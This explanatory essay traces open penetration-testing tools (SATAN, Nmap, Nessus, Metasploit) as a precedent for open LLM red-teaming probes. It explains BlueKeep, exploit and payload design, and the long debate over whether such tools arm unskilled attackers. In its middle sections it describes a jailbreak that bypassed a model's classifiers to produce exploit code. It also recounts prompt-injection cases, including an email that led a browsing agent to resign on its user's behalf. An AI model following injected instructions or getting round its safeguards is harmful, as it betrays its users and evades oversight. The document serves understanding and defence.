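# Metasploit and other open attack tools as a precedent for open-source LLM vulnerability probes

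## What penetration testers and AI red-teamers do

Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. They do much of this work with free tools that anyone can download, such as Nmap, which finds the machines on a network, and Metasploit, which breaks into them. AI red-teamers do a newer version of this work, making authorised attempts to get an AI system to fail or break its rules. Their free tools include NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, which automate attempts to make a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) misbehave.

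These tools work the same way for a tester with a signed contract and a criminal, who can both download the same file and type the same commands. Security professionals call such tools dual use because they can be used for both defence and attack. Whether publishing them helps defenders more than attackers depends a good deal on what happens between the discovery of a weakness and its use, and on who acts at each step.

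### A software flaw, from discovery to crime

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. A well-documented example is the flaw researchers nicknamed BlueKeep, in Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows that lets people operate a computer from a distance. In its advisory, *Remote Desktop Services Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2019), Microsoft credited the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, under coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the maker and allowing time for a fix. BlueKeep let an attacker with no password install programs, delete data or create accounts with full rights by sending specially crafted requests, and nobody at the machine had to click on anything.

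Microsoft gave the BlueKeep flaw the identifier CVE-2019-0708. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that assigns each known flaw a number, so that the people who make, scan and repair software can be sure they mean the same one. Microsoft released the number on 14 May 2019 together with a patch, an update that removes the flaw. At the time, it knew of nobody who had exploited BlueKeep.

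Simon Pope, Microsoft's director of incident response, wrote in *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) that criminals were "highly likely" to write an exploit, which is code or input that makes use of a particular vulnerability. He also warned that malware using this vulnerability could spread between machines without human help, as the WannaCry ransomware had in 2017. Microsoft even issued fixes for Windows XP and Windows 2003, which it no longer supported.

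But a patch protects only the people who install it. Two weeks later, Microsoft (2019) cited reports that nearly a million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable, and recalled the WannaCry attack of 2017. In March of that year, the company had patched the flaw that WannaCry exploited. In April, a group calling itself the ShadowBrokers published a working exploit, EternalBlue. The ransomware struck on 12 May and infected hundreds of thousands of machines whose owners had had almost sixty days to update.

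A proof of concept usually follows the patch. This is published exploit code that shows a vulnerability is real but may need skill to use. For BlueKeep, a researcher known as zerosum0x0 sent such code to Metasploit's developers that summer, according to *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019) from Rapid7, the security company that owns Metasploit. Metasploit is an exploit framework, which is software that stores exploits as interchangeable modules and runs them in a uniform way. Rapid7's staff and volunteers tested the code, extended it, translated it into Metasploit's programming language, and published the result as a draft module on 6 September 2019.

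The usual aim of that work is a weaponised exploit, which developers have made reliable and built into a framework so that it runs with a few commands. The September module was only partly weaponised. According to Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019), by default it only identified the target's version of Windows and judged whether the machine was likely to be vulnerable. To exploit the machine, the user had to enter details of the target by hand, including how Windows had laid out its memory, and a wrong entry crashed it. The exploit could work on server versions of Windows only if someone had changed a particular setting. Rapid7 published the module at this stage partly to recruit outsiders who could remove such limits. It also gave a reason of principle: "Democratic access to attacker capabilities, including exploits, is critical for defenders".

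A penetration tester would use the module roughly as follows. The client signs an agreement that names the machines and the dates. The tester then runs a scanner, a tool that sends test inputs to a target and reports likely weaknesses without necessarily exploiting them. Metasploit already had one for BlueKeep. The scan might find three unpatched servers. If the client accepts the risk of a crash, the tester runs the exploit against one of them and records how far into the network an intruder could have gone. The tester reports the findings to the client, who patches the servers.

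A working exploit can also expose faults in defences. Rapid7 warned that some intrusion-prevention systems, which cut a connection when they detect an attack, would probably crash the machine they were protecting, because disconnection triggered the BlueKeep exploit. It urged customers to test their own systems against the module, which they could not have done with only a written description of the flaw.

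Criminals have followed much the same steps as testers, but without an agreement or a report. On 2 November 2019 the researcher Kevin Beaumont said that his honeypot, a decoy computer left exposed to attract attacks, was crashing. Microsoft (2019) investigated with Beaumont and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, and traced the crashes to the Metasploit module. The attackers had probably scanned the internet for exposed machines. They then used the module to start a chain of scripts that eventually installed a coin miner, a program that uses the victim's processor to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The miner contacted the same control servers as one from a campaign in September, so Microsoft concluded that the same people were likely behind both, which suggests that an existing criminal group had started using the free module.

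The evidence here supports both sides. In Microsoft's data, crashes of the remote desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day starting on 6 September, the day the module appeared. Botched tests and botched attacks both cause crashes, so the figure does not show how many were criminal. But Microsoft could study the module as easily as the miners could. It added a detection for the module in early September, so customers of its Defender security service were protected weeks before Beaumont's decoy crashed.

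Critics of open tools worry most about the script kiddie, an attacker who runs tools without understanding them. HD Moore, who created Metasploit, recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *HD Moore* that people used to accuse him of "arming the script kids". A script kiddie using the BlueKeep module of September 2019 would mostly have crashed systems. But Rapid7's planned improvements included automatic targeting, which saves professionals time and also supplies knowledge that amateurs lack.

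### A language-model failure, from prompt to fix

A flaw is harder to define in a language model. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in their paper on NVIDIA's tool *garak*, call the idea of an AI vulnerability "nebulous", since the same output may be a failure in one application and acceptable in another. Whether something counts as an attack depends on the application's policy, meaning what its builder intended to allow.

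NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* divides the work into security and content red-teaming. Security red-teaming looks for ways to steal data from a system, tamper with it or shut it down. Content red-teaming looks for ways to make a model say what it should not, such as instructions for a crime. In both, one success proves that a failure is possible. NVIDIA also lists "never malicious" among the defining characteristics of red-teaming, but this describes the tester and can't be determined from the prompt.

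Content red-teamers spend much of their time on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. One jailbreak in June 2026 had unusually large consequences, and the model's developer, Anthropic, described the episode in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only a few trusted partners could use it. Anthropic had trained the model in Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation and block whatever looks like help with a cyberattack.

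Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government, which ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

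Like a software company handling a bug report, Anthropic then reviewed the evidence, judged how serious the problem was and built a fix. As part of that judgment, it gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older one. The test was meant to assess uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with a tool than with the next best means available. On Anthropic's evidence, the uplift was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and not everyone had accepted it while the model was offline. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the severity as contested between the company and the administration.

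The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked request to an older model. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The BlueKeep patch changed how Windows handles connection requests, so the exploit no longer works on an updated machine. The classifier, by contrast, makes one technique very unlikely to succeed. A differently worded attempt might still work, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. But Anthropic's fix was easier to deploy because it controls the safeguards on Fable 5 centrally. A single update covered every user, whereas the owners of a million Windows machines each had to act.

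Software security also has a common scale for the severity of flaws. Jailbreaks had no equivalent until Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on four factors: the uplift a jailbreak provides, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have rated as severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

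### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The Amazon researchers typed their own requests and read the answers. The other main kind of attack on language models is prompt injection, in which text placed in the model's input overrides the instructions of the application's owner. In these attacks, the user is often the victim rather than the attacker.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, describes a recruiter whose software uses a language model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows the instruction, even though the candidate never had access to the software. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attack arrives inside a document, web page or email that the model was going to read anyway.

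It works because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likens the weakness to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a command into a website's form and the database runs it. David C thinks this comparison is dangerous, because programmers can prevent SQL injection by strictly separating commands from data, but language models have no such separation to enforce and, David C suspects, may never have one.

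OpenAI trained an AI system to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read a user's email and act on it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack, in which the system planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The agent's error was to follow instructions from someone other than its user. Unlike a jailbreak, the attack didn't require forbidden content, since the model would properly write a resignation letter for anyone who asked. OpenAI retrained the model against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, but expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

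People constantly confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", was already complaining about this in March 2024, in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. If it has not, the attack is not prompt injection.

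Official usage is looser. NIST classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks and notes that injected text can itself contain a jailbreak. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, defines prompt injection as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which includes most jailbreaks. OWASP (2026) was therefore ranking a broad category when it put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications. The ranking also relies on practitioners' judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, recorded incidents alone would not have put prompt injection in the top ten. OWASP says few of these attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. That may well be right, but it is difficult to check.

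An attacker can also combine an attack on a model with an ordinary software exploit. In 2025, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through the material it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

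### The tools and their dates

Many of the best red-teamers type prompts by hand. To run attacks in volume, red-teamers can use probe libraries, which are published collections of automated attack inputs for language models. These include code to send the inputs and a detector or scorer that checks the replies to see whether each attack succeeded. Derczynski and colleagues compare garak to Nmap, which also sends something to a target and analyses what comes back, and to Metasploit, which also lets contributors add new attacks as they discover them.

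Every such tool has a steward, the person, company or institute that controls its code, name and releases. The steward is not always the original author. The table lists the year each tool was first released publicly and who released it.

| Year | Tool | Released by | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | SATAN | Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema | Scanner |
| 1997 | Nmap | Gordon Lyon ("Fyodor") | Scanner |
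| 1998 | Nessus | Renaud Deraison | Scanner |
| 2003 | Metasploit | HD Moore | Exploit framework |
| 2023 | garak | Leon Derczynski | Probe library |
| 2024 | PyRIT | Microsoft | Probe library |

Publishing such a tool is a bigger step than disclosing a flaw. In explaining its safeguards, Anthropic cites a long-held view among security people that responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Yet the same safeguards block Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. Someone can support publicizing BlueKeep, with its CVE number and patch, and still doubt that everyone should have a module that breaks into unpatched machines.

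## How Nmap, Nessus and Metasploit work

A penetration tester usually first finds out which programs on a machine accept network connections, then checks those programs for known flaws, and then tries to break in. Nmap does the first job, Nessus the second and Metasploit the third, although their functions overlap more than the labels "scanner" and "exploit framework" suggest.

Metasploitable 2, a practice machine, makes the sequence easier to follow. It is a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) that its makers deliberately filled with vulnerabilities. HD Moore announced it in Rapid7's *Introducing Metasploitable 2!* (2012) as a "punching bag" for tools like Metasploit. Its flaws are old and well documented. Rapid7's *Metasploitable 2 Exploitability Guide* warns users never to expose it to a hostile network.

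### Finding open ports with Nmap

Programs that accept network connections listen on ports, numbered from 0 to 65535 on each machine. A web server usually listens on port 80 and a mail server on port 25. Nmap finds the ports in use by relying on how ordinary connections begin. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and email, the caller sends a short packet marked SYN, the other machine answers with SYN/ACK, and the caller confirms with ACK.

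Nmap's default scan sends a SYN packet and classifies the port by the reply. According to Nmap's *TCP SYN (Stealth) Scan (-sS)*, a SYN/ACK means the port is open, and a reset packet (RST) means it is closed. If nothing comes back, Nmap tries again and eventually marks the port "filtered", which usually means a firewall is dropping the packets. Nmap also uses this label when it receives certain network error messages. Nmap never sends the final ACK. The tester's operating system, which did not start the exchange, responds to the unexpected SYN/ACK with a reset, and the target abandons the half-made connection.

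Nmap scans more slowly when ports don't reply. In the sample scan in Nmap's documentation, two ports replied within about 15 milliseconds, but Nmap waited more than a second for the third before trying again. On a fast network with no firewall, Nmap can scan thousands of ports a second.

Services that use UDP, a simpler protocol with no opening exchange, are harder to scan. An open UDP port often sends no reply, and neither does a port behind a firewall, so Nmap can't tell them apart and labels both "open|filtered". Closed ports usually send an error message, but Nmap's *Port Scanning Techniques* explains that many operating systems limit how often they send one, which slows the scan.

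A TCP scan of all 65,536 ports on the practice machine found 30 open. Nmap looked up each open port in a table of more than 2,200 services and printed the name of the service that normally uses it. It found no name for seven of the 30. These names can be wrong. Nmap labelled port 1524 "ingreslock", after the service registered there, but the program listening on it was a backdoor that gives full control of the machine to anyone who connects. Administrators also move services to different ports for legitimate reasons. Nmap's *Chapter 7. Service and Application Version Detection* says that when internet providers blocked port 80 after two major worms, many users moved their personal web servers to another port.

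To identify the program itself, Nmap has to make a full connection. Nmap's *Technique Described* sets out the procedure. Nmap first waits about five seconds, because many mail, file-transfer and login servers send a line of identifying text, called a banner, when a connection opens. It compares the banner with about 3,000 stored patterns, some of which also extract the version number. If no banner arrives, or if it reveals only the type of service, Nmap sends test messages, starting with those that suit the port. One is an ordinary request for a web page, which draws recognisable replies from web servers and many other programs. By default Nmap skips the messages least likely to produce a useful reply. If a reply matches no stored pattern, Nmap prints it in a form that the user can send to the developers, who use these submissions to add new patterns.

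The first step is enough for port 21 on the practice machine, because the banner there gives the name and version of the file-transfer program, vsFTPd 2.3.4.

### Checking for known flaws with Nessus

A tester could look up that version, vsftpd 2.3.4, and learn that an unknown intruder had put a backdoor in its source code and that quite a few people downloaded the program before anyone noticed. Nessus automates this kind of lookup. It runs a large collection of small programs, called plugins, each of which tests for a particular problem. Tenable, which develops Nessus, says a plugin contains information about the vulnerability, a simplified set of repairs and the algorithm for the test. The descriptive part of Tenable's plugin *UnrealIRCd Backdoor Detection*, which concerns another program on the practice machine, begins with an identification number, the flaw's CVE number, a name and a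 short summary.

Tenable had 15,385 plugins in September 2007, according to its *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know about 15,385 Nessus Plugins* (2007). The count has since reached 291,531 plugins, which cover 111,328 CVE numbers. Plugins outnumber flaws partly because several suppliers ship the same software with their own packages and fixes, and Nessus needs a separate check for each supplier's version.

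Tenable published a plugin to check for the vsftpd backdoor only two days after researchers reported it on 4 July 2011. Tenable's *vsftpd Smiley Face Backdoor* (2011) rates the backdoor as high severity and recommends replacing the program with a copy compiled from legitimate source code. The check runs over the network and depends on two other plugins, one that finds services and one that identifies the type and version of file-transfer server. If those plugins fail to recognise the server, the check may miss the backdoor.

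Most false alarms come from version numbers. Suppliers often "back-port" a security fix, adding it to an older version of a program without moving customers to the newest one. The banner may still show the old number, so a check that relies on it reports a flaw the supplier has already fixed. A check can also miss a real flaw if an administrator has edited the banner of a vulnerable program to make it look patched, though this is rarer, according to Nmap's documentation.

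A scanner works better if the tester gives it a username and password, because it can then log in and look at the installed updates. Juniper, which makes network equipment and a scanner of its own, says findings from such checks are unlikely to be false, apart from some Windows updates. Its manual advises users to flag anything the scanner read from a banner as a false positive. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) independently tested seven popular scanners in *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*. They concluded that the scanners were useful when the tester had login details, but that people still had to supplement the results by hand.

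Nessus can also miss a flaw that it has a plugin for. In *Network vulnerability scanners benchmark*, the security company Pentest-Tools.com compared the flaws that each scanner had a check for with those it detected, and found the widest gap in Nessus. Pentest-Tools.com sells a competing scanner, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, but comparing scanners by their number of checks does ignore the difference between having a check for a flaw and detecting it.

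The surest way to check for a vulnerability is to try the attack. Nmap has an optional script for the same vsftpd backdoor. According to Nmap's *Script ftp-vsftpd-backdoor*, the script tries to exploit the backdoor and run a harmless command. If the command works, the backdoor is almost certainly present. Nmap's developers categorize the script as both "exploit" and "vuln", and the user can replace the harmless command with another.

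### Metasploit's interchangeable parts

In 2003 Moore worked on the penetration-testing team of a small security firm, which relied on a collection of exploits from public and semi-underground sources. After three attempts to organize the collection, he decided to write something better in his spare time. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) lists what was wrong with almost all the public exploit code he studied.

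Many such exploits overflowed a buffer, the memory a program sets aside for input. If the program does not check the input's length, any excess spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the return address, which is the location of the processor's next instructions. An attacker who puts the right value there can make the processor run instructions hidden in the input. Security people call these instructions shellcode because they traditionally open a shell, a command prompt on the target.

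Public exploits tended to contain a single, fixed return address. But the correct address can change with the target's version, language and update level, so an exploit that worked on its writer's machine could fail on most others. Exploit writers also rarely recorded how much room the vulnerability left for shellcode, or which characters would spoil the attack. Many programs, for example, treat a zero byte as the end of a piece of text and ignore whatever follows. The shellcode was often obsolete, and a tester who wanted to replace it first had to rediscover these limits, usually by experimenting on a copy of the target. Moore concluded that the typical proof of concept was useless for professional work.

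Moore was describing a problem that his own product solved, but his co-developer, known as spoonm, gave specific examples at the time. In a post to a security mailing list, spoonm (2004) explained that each public exploit for a flaw in Serv-U, a file-transfer program, was written for a particular language and version of Windows. A wrong choice crashed the service, so the attacker had only one attempt. Another public exploit used an address that was valid for 2% of the affected products, according to the maker of the vulnerable software.

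Metasploit puts the exploit and the payload, which earlier exploit writers had combined, in separate modules. An exploit module contains the details specific to one vulnerability: how to reach the flaw, which memory addresses to use for each version of the target, how much space the payload can take up, and which characters it must avoid. A payload module contains the code that runs on the target if the exploit succeeds. This code might open a command prompt, add a user account, or send back a signal to confirm that the attack worked.

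An exploit's job ends when the target starts running the payload, and after that it hardly matters which flaw the exploit used. A Windows payload can do the same thing whether it arrived through a mail server or a database. So any exploit can deliver any payload that is written for the target's operating system and processor and meets the exploit's stated limits. Metasploit compares the exploit's description with each payload's and offers the user only the payloads that should be compatible.

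Encoders remove forbidden characters from a payload. A simple encoder combines each byte with a key using XOR, an operation that flips some of the bits and flips them back when applied again. With the key 5A in base-16 notation, a forbidden 00 becomes 5A. A short decoder at the front of the payload restores the 00 once the code is in the target's memory. Metasploit picks a key that leaves no forbidden characters in the result. The default encoder that spoonm described took up only 23 bytes, but even that can be too many when space is tight.

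The usual remedy is to send the payload in stages, with a small first part that fetches the rest over the network. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released*, from July 2026, describes a recent version of this for flaws that let an attacker run a single typed command. The developers moved most of one 2,374-character command to a server the tester controls, so that only 38 characters had to pass through the flaw.

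If the attack succeeds, the payload opens a session, a connection through which the tester controls the target. A "bind" payload makes the target listen on a port for the tester to connect to. A "reverse" payload makes the target connect back to the tester's machine, which helps when a firewall blocks incoming connections but allows outgoing ones. Post-exploitation modules can then use the session to do things like collect passwords or list the programs on the machine. These modules also work regardless of how the tester got in.

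The uniform format did not by itself make exploits reliable. Moore recalls that the core developers completely rewrote the first two or three modules from most new contributors, without taking credit, until the newcomers learned the standard. The format had a place for the correct memory addresses, but someone had to work them out. In 2019, Rapid7's first BlueKeep module still made users enter the target's memory layout by hand.

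### Two break-ins on the practice machine

The practice machine runs UnrealIRCd on port 6667, a chat server with a backdoor that went unnoticed for months. In the guide's demonstration, the user enters the name of the matching exploit module and the target's network address, then starts the attack. The user doesn't need to choose a payload because Metasploit has a default. Metasploit connects, sends a command through the backdoor and opens a session. The user then checks which account the session is running under and finds that it is "root", the account with full control of a Unix or Linux machine.

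To attack port 3632, the user again names a module and an address, and Metasploit again opens a session. The program on that port, distccd, spreads the work of compiling software across several computers, but it will also run an attacker's commands. This time the session runs under the account "daemon", which has few rights. The tester must find a second flaw that lets an ordinary user become root to take over the whole machine. Rapid7's guide does not yet document such flaws.

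Several other ways into the practice machine require no exploit. The main administrative account's password is the account name, and three old remote-login services accept connections as root from any computer. Metasploit also includes a module that abuses the settings of a shared folder to give an anonymous visitor access to the machine's entire file system. Metasploit's developers class this as an auxiliary module because it does not execute a payload, following the definition in Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework*.

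### How many combinations the design gives

According to Moore's 2010 account, Metasploit 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, which would make 513 combinations if every exploit worked with every payload. However, the original announcement, *Metasploit Framework 2.0 Released!* (Moore, 2004), and *Security tool more harmful than helpful?* (Lemos, 2004) both list 18 exploits, so the true maximum was probably 486.

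The real number of pairs was much lower, mainly because payloads are specific to an operating system. Going by the names in the announcement, 14 exploits attacked Windows programs and nine payloads ran on Windows, which gives 126 pairs. Three Linux exploits and seven Linux payloads add 21. The remaining exploit made a machine running Solaris, a version of Unix, run a typed command. Three payloads were of that kind, which brings the total to 150, less than a third of the maximum. Most of the other eight payloads, written for BSD and for Solaris on Intel processors, had no obvious matching exploit in the list.

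Some of the 150 would have failed in practice too. A payload might be too long for the space a flaw allowed, especially after encoding, or a firewall could block its connection.

Even so, the developers got about 150 working attacks from 45 modules, and each new Windows payload could improve up to 14 exploits at once. Within two months of the release, a new developer, Matt Miller, had added a payload that injected VNC, a program for viewing and controlling another computer's screen. The existing exploits could use it without being rewritten.

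The collection is much larger now than when Metasploit (2007) gave the totals for version 3.0, which the developers had rewritten from scratch in a different programming language. Metasploit's documentation site listed 6,168 modules in early 2026. The site updates this count automatically, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up* (2023).

| Type of module | March 2007 | Early 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
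| Exploit | 177 | 2,629 | Uses a vulnerability to run a payload |
| Payload | 104 | 1,706 | Runs on the target, usually to open a session |
| Auxiliary | 30 | 1,327 | Scans, gathers data or crashes services, without a payload |
| Post-exploitation | – | 431 | Works through a session that is already open |
| Encoder | 17 | 49 | Rewrites a payload to remove forbidden characters |
| Nop | 3 | 14 | Supplies filler instructions that do nothing |
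| Evasion | – | 12 | Builds payload files that antivirus software may miss |

Multiplying exploits by payloads now gives about 4.5 million, but this figure is even less meaningful than 513 was, because the modules cover many more kinds of system. Almost half of the auxiliary modules, 652, are scanners, so a tester can do some of the work of Nmap and Nessus without leaving Metasploit. Rapid7 counted 422 new modules in the two years to July 2026.

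### The skill that remains

These tools let people carry out attacks with much less technical knowledge than they once needed. Nmap users can scan a network without understanding TCP. Nessus users don't have to read thousands of security advisories and work out a test for each. Metasploit's exploit modules contain the addresses and limits that Moore had to find by experiment, and with its payloads and encoders, users don't have to write machine code to fit an awkward space. Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Lemos in 2004 that Metasploit saved network administrators a lot of coding time.

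Choosing a target still takes judgement. The practice machine has a single address, and nearly every open port on it can be exploited. A company may have thousands of machines, and its scan results will include false alarms. The tester has to decide which findings to believe, which machines lead to anything valuable, and whether an exploit might crash a system the client needs. A wrong guess could be serious, as with the Serv-U exploits that allowed only one attempt.

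Staying unnoticed is even harder for a beginner. Testers have long called Nmap's default method the "stealth scan" because it never completes a connection, but widely used intrusion-detection systems and even personal firewalls can recognise it. Nmap's documentation describes an attack on a laptop at the CanSecWest security conference. The laptop's owner saw the traffic, scanned the attacking machine and found a port that revealed the domain name of a small security company. The owner immediately knew who was responsible and had the hotel's front desk ring the attacker's room.

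Metasploit's developers have changed their approach to detection. In 2004, according to Lemos, they were putting recognisable signatures into the software to help security companies spot attacks made with it. Rapid7's 2026 release makes attacks harder to spot. It randomises pieces of code that had been the same in every Windows payload, and it lets users disguise a session's traffic, for example as someone browsing Amazon. Rapid7 presents this as realism, since testers need to imitate attackers who hide. Users also need to know less about hiding, although someone still has to judge which disguise would look normal on a given network.

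Using the access is the least automated part. The session on port 3632 gave the tester only a low-privilege account, with no guidance on what to do next. Post-exploitation modules can collect passwords and files, but a tester has to understand the organisation to know which of them matter, and a thief has to find a way to profit from them.

Rapid7 has begun to connect Metasploit to AI applications that might supply some of this judgement. The 2026 release includes a server that gives them access to 16 of the framework's functions. Twelve can only read information, such as which exploits match the services on a network. The other four, which include running modules and typing into sessions, stay off until the user enables them. In Rapid7's example, a language model picks a target, finds a suitable exploit, runs it and interprets the session's output. Rapid7 gives no figures for how often this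 succeeds.

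## The argument that open tools arm unskilled attackers

Security people have had much the same argument about free attack tools several times since 1995, and a few have argued both sides. Nearly everyone accepts that criminals use the tools. The disagreement is about what those criminals would do without the tools and how many defenders can benefit from them.

### SATAN, 1995

The justification for publishing such tools goes back at least to *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It* (Farmer and Venema, 1993), a guide for system administrators. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema then wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which scanned machines over a network and listed the flaws it found, with a description of each and how to fix it. Farmer planned to release it free on the internet on 5 April 1995. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*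 (Brown, 1995) reports that his employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him when he made the plan known, though Farmer called the parting mutual.

Newspapers compared the release of SATAN to handing out weapons. The Oakland Tribune likened it to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses, and the San Jose Mercury likened it to offering free rocket launchers at the local library. The New York Times printed the claim that SATAN found vulnerabilities "for which we have no solutions". SATAN's developers collected some of the predictions in *Quotes about SATAN*.

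This last claim was wrong if Brown was right that all the flaws were already public. But Brown added that the information was hard to find and put together, and that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. Two days before the release, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which collected reports of break-ins, made a more careful criticism in *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995). CERT/CC wrote that the flaws were not new, but that an easy tool for finding them increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them.

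The predicted wave of attacks did not arrive that week. On 7 April, Christopher Klaus remarked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995) that the internet seemed to have survived. He thought SATAN was too cumbersome for most intruders. It needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, as well as the programming language Perl and a web browser. Klaus distributed a competing scanner and advertised it in the same message. Leo Bicknell replied the same day. He agreed that the scare was hype but argued that any computer science undergraduate could run SATAN.

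Klaus also asked whether CERT/CC had seen a dramatic increase in break-ins. CERT/CC reported that incidents rose again in 1995, but that growth had slowed for the first time since it opened in 1988. It thought this was partly because other response teams now served particular groups, so some victims may have reported elsewhere. The figures show no sign of a catastrophe, but they could easily miss a smaller effect. A proper test would need records of which tools intruders used. Howard studied 4,299 incidents reported to CERT/CC between 1989 and 1995, but SATAN was available for only the last nine months of that period.

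Defenders did react to the release. That day, Silicon Graphics, which had just lost Farmer, published details of the patches for the flaws SATAN looked for, according to a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's incident team. Within three weeks, programmers had written two free programs, Courtney and Gabriel, that warned administrators when someone was scanning their systems with SATAN (Gallivan, 1995, *InternetWorld Diary*). SATAN also put some legitimate users at risk. CERT/CC's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) warned that early versions had a flaw that could disclose a password.

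For *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, Farmer surveyed about 2,200 systems in late 1996 to see how well administrators had protected them. Most were prominent or commercial websites. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reported that nearly a third of the internet's most used sites were highly vulnerable. Banks did worse, and in *Conclusions and Recommendations* Farmer put 68% of 660 bank sites in one of his two categories of vulnerability. He called these figures upper limits because he did not break in to confirm them. Even so, about 20 months after administrators got a free tool for finding such problems, many had not run it or had not acted on the results.

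### Nmap and Metasploit

Nmap's author, known as Fyodor, published it in September 1997 in *Phrack*, a magazine for hackers. The program was about 2,000 lines long, and he planned no further versions. Fyodor said openly in *The Art of Port Scanning* that the techniques would suit anyone exploring a network, "including hackers". Nmap's list of press coverage includes favourable reviews and an award in 1998.

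In March 1999, John Green, of an intrusion-detection team at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, told an online briefing that Nmap was behind a new pattern of scans his team had noticed just before Christmas. A Wired story, which Parker (1999) forwarded in *Nmap gets more media*, reported Green's view that Nmap took much of the brute force out of hacking. Nmap could also send decoy packets that made a scan appear to come from many places. Harrison (1999) wrote in *New Generation of Scanning Tools Mask Source of Attack* that a fairly unsophisticated intruder in the target's own city could use Nmap to imitate a coordinated group of foreign attackers. This raised the possibility that Nmap might explain the attacks on Pentagon computers from as many as 15 locations worldwide that the US deputy secretary of defense had recently described to Congress. One expert told Harrison that the attacks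 fitted Nmap, and another that they did not.

*When Good Scanners Go Bad* (Harrison, 1999) reported that Green's team had meanwhile begun using Nmap on its own networks. Green called this "a suffer-along scenario" in which administrators could at least learn what hackers knew about them. HD Moore spoke at the same briefing, four years before Metasploit. He had written Nlog, which stored Nmap's results in a database so administrators could check them for signs of trouble. Stephen Northcutt, then a security consultant, pointed out that an attacker could use the two programs to map networks in advance, wait for a new exploit and look up which systems it would work on.

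Metasploit's first critics mostly thought it was a bad tool rather than a dangerous one. Moore recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that people who noticed version 1.0 in October 2003 told him to drop it. After version 2.0 came out in April 2004, they called it "a crappy script kiddie tool". The criticism came largely from experienced exploit writers, who took Metasploit for a wrapper around other people's work and looked down on its likely users.

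Peter Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, called Metasploit dangerous. He told Lemos that about ten academics and serious researchers might find it interesting, along with "about 10,000 kiddies who will blow each other's virtual brains out". Northcutt, who had seen the danger in combining Nmap and Nlog, defended Moore's new tool, saying it didn't change anything because attackers already wrote exploits by hand.

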